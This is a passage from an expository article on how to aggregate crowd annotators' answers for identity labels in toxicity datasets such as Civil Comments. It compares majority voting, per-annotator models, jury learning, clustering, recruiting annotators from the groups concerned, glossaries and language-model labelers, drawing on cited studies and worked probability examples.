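This happens because the model treats annotators' mistakes as independent once the true label is known. If A to D each caught half of the references independently, all four would give the same answer on only one reference in eight. In the example they agree on all 20 because they share the same gap in knowledge. Under the model, it is much more likely that E made ten false ticks than that A to D all missed the same ten references.

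The model can also correct a majority. Suppose D knows the term too, so that two of the five people tick the coded comments. Majority vote would still reject the label, but the model's value of *w* for those comments starts at 0.40, rises to 0.44, 0.52 and 0.70, and approaches 1. This happens because D and E agree on comment after comment, which makes it more likely that A, B and C are missing something.

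In Civil Comments, informed annotators seldom have this support. If one annotator in ten knows a term, only 11 percent of comments with six annotators get two or more people who know it, and the same two people rarely label another comment together. Users of the model should therefore read some of the comments on which a supposedly unreliable annotator dissented before they give that person's answers less weight.

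Davani and colleagues object that methods of this kind still reduce the answers to one label and hide how much people disagreed. This objection is serious for labels of hate speech or emotion, but less so for identity labels, because most of them have a correct answer.

### Predicting each annotator

Davani and colleagues kept the annotators separate for longer. They compared three ways of training BERT to predict what each person would answer:

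- The *ensemble* trains a complete classifier for each annotator.
- The *multi-label model* has one classifier with a separate output for each annotator.
- The *multi-task model* also shares its representation of the text, but gives each annotator a separate layer that training adjusts to that person's answers.

All three models skip answers an annotator never gave. They predict an answer for every annotator in the dataset and take the majority as the final label. The researchers tested them on seven yes-or-no tasks, one on hate speech and six on emotions. The multi-task model was at least as accurate as a classifier trained on majority labels. Disagreement among its predicted answers also tracked real disagreement better than the usual estimates of uncertainty. The clearest benefit is therefore in calibration, because the final vote discards the minority answers the model predicted.

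The accuracy test is also limited because posts in the hate speech data had about three annotators each. If 40 percent of a large pool would call a post hateful, three people drawn at random will produce a "hateful" majority 35 percent of the time. The test would mark a model wrong in those cases even if it predicted the whole pool perfectly. In the HateXplain test, a model of this type did worse on disputed posts than one trained on majority labels, but the "correct" labels there also came from only three people per post.

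Predicting how individual annotators would answer could in theory help even when nobody ticked the right label, as with the gender dysphoria comment. If other annotators ticked "Transgender" on similar comments, a model could predict that they would tick it here too, while counting the existing answers would miss the label.

But the model would need enough answers from each person to learn how that person reads such comments. In the hate speech data, 18 people labeled about 4,800 posts each. In Civil Comments, 4,592 identity annotators labeled about 566 comments each, and only about three of those would count as mentioning transgender people under the usual threshold. Computation is a smaller obstacle, except for the ensemble, which would require 4,592 classifiers. The multi-task model would need one extra layer per annotator, which would add about 7 million parameters to BERT's 110 million.

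Annotators' own inconsistency also limits any such prediction. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks.

### Using facts about the annotators

A model can learn from facts that many annotators share instead of from one person's record. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used the toxicity survey of 17,280 people, in which five annotators rated each comment from 0 to 4. They gave a language model the comment and a short description of the annotator, with demographic facts and answers to questions about the person's experience online, such as whether toxic comments are a problem. The errors below are average distances between the predicted and actual values.

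| Information besides the text | Error on one person's rating | Error on a comment's average rating | Error on the variance of its ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| Annotator codes | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| Demographic facts | 0.79 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Demographic facts and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Fleisig and colleagues added a second model that predicts which group a comment targets, so that their program could predict how annotators from that group would rate it. The error on those annotators' average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59, and from 0.96 to 0.80 on comments they found at least somewhat offensive. This is direct evidence that predictions improved for people whom a majority vote may override, though some of them agreed with the majority.

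The gain was uneven. For transgender annotators, the error on individual ratings was above 1.24, among the worst of any group. The model that predicts which groups a comment targets was exactly right on only 58 of 100 comments and at least partly right on 81.

The method is circular for identity labels. A program has to detect that a comment is about transgender people before it can estimate how transgender people would read it, and if it can detect that reliably, it already has the label.

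Fleisig and colleagues wanted to reduce the need for sensitive questions. A model given only an annotator's race, use of social media and opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem had an error of 0.79, about the same as a model given all the demographic facts. Asking fewer questions protects privacy, but a full set of answers can still single people out, since fewer than 9 percent of the different combinations of answers in the survey belonged to more than one annotator.

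The researchers also warn against substituting predicted opinions for real people, because this could turn a group into a single imagined voice. They suggest using the predictions to choose which comments to ask the group about. That would suit identity labels too, because a wrong prediction would lead to an unnecessary consultation rather than a wrong label.

### Choosing whose answers count

Most of these methods still end with a vote or an average over whoever happened to annotate the data. *Jury learning*, the system of Gordon and colleagues, lets the user decide who votes:

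1. The user describes the people who should fill the seats of a jury, usually 12. A seat may require, for example, a Black woman or a political conservative.
2. A model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the new text, using the text, that person's earlier ratings and the groups to which the person belongs.
3. The program draws many juries that fit the description and averages the predicted ratings within each one.
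4. It reports the result of the median jury and how many of the juries would have decided differently.

Gordon and colleagues tested the system on the same toxicity survey. Its average error on individual ratings was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. A version given people's groups but not their individual records had an error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from people's own earlier answers, which fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographic facts add little once a model has such answers.

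The standard classifier predicted Black annotators' answers much less accurately than Asian annotators', with errors of 1.12 and 0.83. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. It also reduced the error on the average rating from 0.41 to 0.27 on 550 comments with ten annotators each.

The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analyzed 16 of the designs. In these designs, non-white people had 2.9 times and non-binary people 31.5 times the representation they had among the dataset's annotators. If a group has few annotators, however, the same few people's predicted answers will fill its seats repeatedly. The program rejects groups that are too small for its sampling and prompts the user to collect more data.

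A user who picks the jury may seem able to pick the result. Gordon and colleagues reply that a majority vote also gives some people more influence than others, even though no one chose those people. Their program can show the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, so others can see how much the decision depends on who is on the jury.

For identity labels, an annotator's past answers are a better basis for selection than membership of a group. Civil Comments has no demographic data on its annotators, but a user could choose a jury by how people labelled other comments. A jury for comments on gender dysphoria might consist of annotators who ticked "Transgender" on several other comments containing that term.

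### Clustering by agreement

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tried to compensate for having few answers per person by clustering annotators who gave similar answers. They measured similarity by how often each pair agreed on the texts both had labeled, and used no other facts about the annotators. The majority answer in each cluster became that cluster's label. A model learned to predict the clusters' labels and took a vote among its predictions.

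They applied the approach to sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages, most of them African. Where every annotator had labeled every text, each person counted as a separate cluster. The multi-task version averaged a macro-F1 of 73.9 for hate speech, compared with 61.2 for training on majority labels. The averages were 49.2 and 45.1 for emotion, and 54.1 and 42.7 for sentiment.

Some of the largest gains again come from comparisons with classifiers that had learned almost nothing. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, always answering "negative" would give a macro-F1 of about 23.7, and the model trained on majority labels scored 23.5. The best clustered model scored 71.8. For Mozambican Portuguese, always answering "neutral" would give 26.5, the same score as the majority-label model. Models of individual annotators are a fairer baseline. On English hate speech, clustering raised the multi-task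 score only from 71.9 to 73.6, less than the variation between training runs.

Belay and colleagues scored every model against the majority label, so the gains are in how accurately the models predict that label. Their test can't measure whether the clusters preserved minority answers. When the rest of a cluster outvotes an annotator, that annotator's answer is lost, just as in an ordinary majority vote.

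The method also requires annotators who labelled the same comments. If Jigsaw distributed comments at random, two identity annotators of Civil Comments would have fewer than one comment in common on average, far too few to measure their agreement. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each person with the aggregated labels.

None of these modeling studies used identity labels. They covered toxicity, offensiveness, hate speech, abuse, sentiment, emotion, irony and stance, so their gains are a reason to try the methods on identity labels but don't show how well the methods would work there. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) came somewhat closer in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, where annotators marked the words that name the target of an insult. Agreement was no better than chance, at −0.05 on Krippendorff's alpha.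 But when the researchers read 30 passages that three annotators had marked and two had not, 29 did name a target. Many comments mentioned the target more than once, and annotators had marked different mentions. A model that predicted each annotator's marks would have learned which mentions each person tended to mark, while a clearer instruction would have removed most of the disagreement.

### When the user needs a yes or a no

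Even if a dataset keeps every annotator's answer, anyone selecting comments about Muslims must still include or exclude each one. Measuring a classifier's bias is an exception, because a tester can weight comments instead of sorting them. For other purposes, keeping the answers lets each user choose a rule that fits the task and lets others check how the results would differ under another rule.

The rule can also exclude a comment instead of labeling it. Pachinger and colleagues collected up to five answers for each of 1,983 Wikipedia comments from an earlier Jigsaw dataset. They labeled a comment as not toxic only if it had at most one "toxic" vote and at least two "not toxic" votes. They discarded comments with two "toxic" votes and two or three "not toxic" ones, and labeled most of the rest as toxic. Two dissenters out of five could therefore get a comment discarded, but not labeled toxic.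 Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.57 to 0.64, partly because the rule had removed many of the disputed comments.

Discarding disputed comments would be a poor choice for identity labels because it would remove many of the coded references from the data. A well-informed reader could check the disputed comments instead. In the earlier example of 10,000 comments with ten annotators each, a threshold of five ticks missed about 90 of the 100 coded references. About 230 comments had two, three or four ticks. Reading those would recover 69 of the missing references and add no false labels, provided the reader makes no mistakes. A reader with little time could use the rows to find and start with the comments ticked by people who have recognized the same term elsewhere.

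## Changing who annotates and what they are shown

Rereading comments with two to four ticks won't turn up the gender dysphoria comment, because none of its ten annotators ticked an LGBT+ box. If the same ten people also left those boxes blank on a comment about bus fares, any rule that uses only the votes would have to give both comments the same label, whatever its thresholds or weights.

In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, about four of the 100 coded references get no tick, which leaves them hidden among some 8,090 unrelated comments that also get none. The example assumed that the rest of the comment gives uninformed annotators a hint. Without the hint, they would tick the box no more often than on an unrelated comment, and 32 of the 100 references would get no tick. A model that reads the text could find some of these, but only if annotators had ticked similar comments. Otherwise,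 developers need different answers, which they can seek by choosing other annotators, explaining the terms, pointing out possible references or having software do the labeling.

### Recruiting from the groups concerned

*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), a study of hate speech detection, presents the case for choosing annotators from the group that a text targets, because they have cultural knowledge and experience that a random crowd may lack. For identity labels, the knowledge matters more than the experience. The next table uses the invented term from earlier, which 60 percent of a group's members and 8 percent of other people know.

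| Ten annotators | At least half tick the label | Nobody ticks it |
|---|---|---|
| All outsiders | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Five members, five outsiders | 46% | 0.2% |
| All members | 87% | under 0.01% |

To get this benefit, developers have to send each comment to members of the group it mentions, which means guessing the group before anyone has labeled the comment. Sending all 448,000 comments to five members of each of ten groups would avoid the guessing but take 22.4 million answers, compared with the 2.6 million in Jigsaw's file.

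Recruiting a crowd that mirrors the population is easier, but it does little for coded terms. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that "diverse recruitment is not enough" if developers then aggregate the answers. Workers on crowdsourcing platforms also do not mirror the population. When only a few people read each text, they may all lack the relevant background. A few prolific annotators can also dominate a dataset.

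Even a perfect cross-section of the population could fail at identity labeling. If the group in the example makes up 5 percent of the population, about 11 percent of a representative crowd knows the term. That is almost the same share as in the binomial model's pool, where the usual threshold missed nine out of ten coded references.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest that developers choose openly between "democratic" labeling, in which everyone's answer counts equally, and "expert-driven" labeling, in which better-informed people decide. They count lived experience as a form of expertise. Identity labels usually have a correct answer, so the way they are assigned should be closer to expert-driven labeling.

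But membership of a group is only a rough sign of that expertise. Many of the terms in *SLAyiNG*, a dataset of queer slang (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025), come from African American English or from small subcommunities. A gay man may never have seen slang from an online forum for transgender people, for example. The researchers therefore plan to ask recruits how familiar they are with queer slang, as well as asking about their demographics.

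Members of a group may also disagree with each other, and Veloso and colleagues point out that it is unclear how many must find a use of a word offensive before it counts as harmful. Identity labels avoid part of this problem because people outside the group can check what a term means, but some terms have no settled meaning. Some of the dataset's sources define "fairy lady" as a feminine lesbian and others as a bisexual person of any gender, so annotators following different definitions would tick different boxes in Civil Comments.

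Annotators might be too quick to see references to their own group, but nobody seems to have measured this for identity labels. In the nearest evidence, which is on hate ratings, *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that people tended mildly to see more hate against their own group than outsiders did, though not in every group. Judging hostility leaves more room for such a tendency than recognizing a mention does.

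The work can be unpleasant. At the toxicity rates that Borkan and colleagues report, the average identity annotator's 566 comments would include about 45 toxic ones if they were chosen at random, and about 161 if they all mentioned homosexual people. A gay annotator assigned the second set would read far more abuse, much of it probably about gay people. Fleisig and colleagues warn that such data collection can place an undue burden on a minority if its members don't get a matching benefit. Developers can limit the burden by asking members only about comments that other annotators are unlikely to understand, though this again requires a way to find those comments.

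### Explaining the terms

Developers can also give ordinary annotators the knowledge they lack. In *Enhancing Hate Speech Annotations with Background Semantics* (2024), Reyero Lobo, Daga and colleagues added explanations to texts for hate speech terms that general annotators were less likely to know. With the explanations, agreement between members of the targeted groups and other people rose by up to 11.3 percent on average, and the non-members' answers moved closer to the members'.

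The direction of the change matters more than the rise in agreement, because two groups can also agree by making the same mistake. The size of the gain is harder to judge, because the 11.3 percent could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. From a starting agreement of 0.50, the first would give 0.56 and the second 0.61. The annotators were also judging hate speech, so learning what a word meant may have changed some annotators' minds about how hostile a text was. The researchers released their raw data and code as The Open University's *preyero/hateRep* (2024), so others can examine the individual changes.

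Explanations help only with the terms someone has thought to explain. Suppose an explanation raises the share of outsiders who know the invented term from 8 to 80 percent. The chance that at least five of ten outsiders tick the label would then be 98 percent, higher than for ten members without the explanation. But if the glossary covers only half of the coded references, the average chance is about 53 percent. Explanations therefore suit established terms such as "gender dysphoria", which dictionaries already define. Recruiting members is more useful for words that outsiders haven't yet written down.

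*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses language models to write background on the people and organizations named in a text, or on the text as a whole, and passes it to a hate speech classifier. Similar notes could give annotators background on more texts, but a wrong explanation would mislead all of them at once.

Annotators can also be given useful information that requires no research into slang, such as the comment an author was answering or a rule on whether "Mexicans" counts as an ethnic group. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey of crowd workers in which more than half wanted more context and over two thirds thought that knowing the purpose of a task would help them.

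Telling annotators what their labels are for can change their answers, though. In another study they cite, people were less willing to say that something broke a rule than to say that it had the features the rule prohibits. Annotators who learn that their labels will help detect hate speech might start to mark attacks on a group instead of mentions of it.

Clearer definitions may resolve more disagreements than knowledge of slang does. *Identifying social group constructions in political online discussions* (Jalali, Hanke and colleagues, 2026) studies disagreements over whether Reddit texts mention a social group, and finds that most came from ambiguity rather than error. This task is closer to identity labeling than research on toxicity is, although the paper defines social groups much more broadly than the Civil Comments list does. References that every annotator missed produce no disagreement,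 however, so a study of disagreements can't count them.

### Suggesting identity terms

Highlighting possible references is a lighter form of help. In the study of 337 difficult Civil Comments texts described earlier, Klu and Sethi compared unaided annotators with annotators who had to confirm software's suggestions and add any terms it had missed.

| | No help | Suggested terms with their category | Suggestions with further processing |
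|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Gwet's AC1) | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Raw agreement | 40.4% | 76.4% | 62.7% |
| Typical time per judgment | 82.5 seconds | 45.5 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Labels added, compared with no help | – | 8 | 11 |
| Labels lost, compared with no help | – | 9 | 8 |

Klu and Sethi describe the third condition in two ways. In one description, the software filters out words it classifies as not referring to people. In the other, it shows annotators whether a term is neutral or pejorative. It is therefore unclear what lowered agreement from 0.76 to 0.63.

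The AC1 of 0.40 probably measures whether annotators marked exactly the same words and gave them the same category, so it does not mean that they could hardly agree on whether a comment mentions a group. AC1 corrects for chance, yet here it is almost the same as the raw agreement, which implies that chance agreement was only about 0.2 percent. If annotators had only chosen between three categories and "none", chance agreement would have been around 25 percent. On such a measure, two people who both saw a reference to Muslims but highlighted different words would count as disagreeing. Highlighting the words in advance removes much of that disagreement without teaching annotators anything.

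Copying could account for the rest. Suppose an unaided person's answer matches the software's suggestion 60 percent of the time. If two thirds of annotators simply accept the suggestion and the others answer as before, agreement rises from 0.40 to

(2/3)² × 1 + 2 × (2/3) × (1/3) × 0.60 + (1/3)² × 0.40 ≈ 0.76,

whether or not the suggestions are right. The three terms cover pairs in which both people copy, one does, and neither does. The shorter working time fits this explanation, but it also fits a more innocent one, that people simply needed less time to find the words.

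The error counts are inconclusive because Klu and Sethi treated the unaided answers as correct. If an annotator recognized a reference only because of a suggestion, that label would have counted as an error. The comparison may also be very small, since 17 total errors and the reported F1 score of 87.4 percent imply only about 59 matching labels, far fewer than the 337 comments.

Klu and Sethi warn that suggestions may bias annotators. In a separate test on toxicity, showing the identity category raised agreement on whether a comment was an identity-based attack, and they noted that the category might have influenced the answers. A developer could measure this bias directly by planting some wrong suggestions and withholding some correct ones. If annotators accept the wrong suggestions, or miss the withheld terms more often than people working without suggestions, the higher agreement has come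 with lower accuracy.

The method is also limited for coded terms, because software can only suggest terms it recognizes. The instructions told annotators not to mark words for places of worship, such as "church" and "mosque", so the study left many kinds of indirect reference untested. Annotators who get used to checking highlights may read the rest of a comment less carefully.

### Software as the annotator

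Software can also label comments without human annotators. After their search for missed references, Reyero Lobo, Daga and colleagues presented a classifier in *Knowledge-Grounded Target Group Language Recognition in Hate Speech* (2023). It uses a knowledge graph, a network of linked concepts, to recognize language about gender and sexual orientation. They report that it matched the best language models of the time and adapted better to new kinds of text. Users can also see which concepts led to a label, whereas a language model of that period gave only a probability.

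Somebody has to keep such a graph up to date as slang changes. Veloso and colleagues note that one of their main sources, the Gender, Sex, and Sexual Orientation ontology, no longer receives updates and is moving to another database.

Any automatic labeler tested against crowd labels loses points for being right where the crowd was wrong. Suppose annotators found 90 of 100 real references and made no false ticks. Software that finds all 100 gets an F1 score of 94.7 percent, while software that copies the annotators' omissions gets 100 percent. A labeler meant to improve on the crowd therefore needs a test set that well-informed people have checked.

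Disagreements between software and annotators can reveal missed references. On a quarter of the training data, Klu and Sethi's exact word matching added 2,511 gender or sexuality labels that the human labels lacked and missed 125 that they included. For race, nationality or ethnicity, it added 4,523 and missed 27. Many of those 4,523 may be nationalities or other senses of words like "black", but some could be references that annotators overlooked or that fell short of the threshold. Reading a few hundred of them would show what share are real references.

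Language models can go beyond a word list because they use the surrounding text. In the most relevant test, Veloso and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, a slang term, its definition and a sentence, and had it rate from 1 to 5 how well the definition fitted. Three researchers did the same for 250 sentences each, and the model's agreement with them averaged 0.746 on Krippendorff's alpha. On 25 sentences that all three researchers rated, their agreement with each other was 0.877.

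The average hides failures on particular terms. Agreement was low for 42.5 percent of terms, which fits 54 of 127. Each term had only about six sentences, so one or two odd ratings could put it in the low group. But the model clearly failed on "anticistamines", a pun on "antihistamines" and "cis" (not transgender) that refers to hormones transgender people take. It rated the definition as not applying at all, even to the sentence "I'm finally going to get my anticistamines!" The model had been given the definition, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

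Models have improved a great deal since then. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked 73 people and more than 40 model configurations whether "they" was singular or plural in 174 passages from Reddit. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 86.2 percent for the annotators' majority vote. The best annotator reached 95.7 percent, so the vote lost a substantial part of what that person knew. Like identity labeling, working out whom "they" refers to depends on context, but it requires no knowledge of coded terms.

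The same study found that people were useful even where they were less accurate, because their reasoning on passages with low agreement exposed inconsistencies in the categories. If Jigsaw had used only a model that put "Mexicans" under Latino with high confidence, the ambiguity of the question might never have been noticed.

Some researchers want models to estimate how a particular group would answer. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which language models predict a group's overall opinion on subjective questions better than human annotators do, including members of the group. This can happen because a handful of members is a small sample. If 60 percent of a group would say "yes", the share among five randomly chosen members is typically off by 22 percentage points, and the share among 20 by 11. A model that is off by 15 points would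 therefore be more accurate than a sample of five members but less accurate than a sample of 20.

Even an accurate forecast of a group's opinion is the wrong target for an identity label. If only 30 percent of a group's members know a piece of slang, about 41 percent would tick the label under the binomial model. A perfect forecast would therefore put the comment below one half and miss the reference, just as a real vote would. It makes more sense to ask the forecasting model what the term means, since the answer doesn't depend on how many members know it.

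No study seems to have tested current models on the Civil Comments identity questions against answers checked by group members. Models would probably do well on "gender dysphoria", a standard medical term that is common in the kind of text they learn from. Their performance on new or local slang is much harder to predict.

Using a model's labels to measure bias carries a particular risk, because the toxicity classifier under test may have learned from similar text and have the same gaps. If neither the labeling model nor the classifier recognizes a coded term, the comments that contain it go into the background, and the test doesn't measure how the classifier treats them as references to the group. Running the same labeling model ten times doesn't help, because every run has the same gap, whereas a crowd of people might include someone who knows the word.

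### Asking what shaped an answer

Developers who keep human annotators can ask them for more than a ticked box. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 crowd workers rate the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement. The workers highlighted the passages that influenced them, tagged each with parts of their identity that felt relevant, such as gender or class, and explained why. The researchers later interviewed five of the workers.

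This is more precise than a demographic profile, because the same person may draw on gender for one text and class for another. Some participants also recognized what they didn't know. One rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed on reflection that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people. An annotator who had left a box blank might also reconsider when asked to explain why.

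But the tags were not always accurate. One woman explained that people on low incomes might feel excluded by luxury products, then tagged the passage with her gender. A researcher who analyzed only the tags would have misread her answer. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether reflection made the ratings better or merely different.

The method is also slow and can be uncomfortable. Participants took 32 minutes on average to complete the introduction and two short texts. Some revisited painful memories or felt guilty about their advantages. Others wrote very little, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as avoiding the demands of the task.

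Fairness ratings depend on values, so it makes sense to ask annotators how their lives shaped their ratings. For identity labels, it would usually be enough to ask which words refer to the group and how the annotator knows. For the gender dysphoria comment, "I work in a clinic" and "my sister is transgender" are both useful answers. A dictionary definition is also useful, and annotators can give one without revealing anything about themselves.
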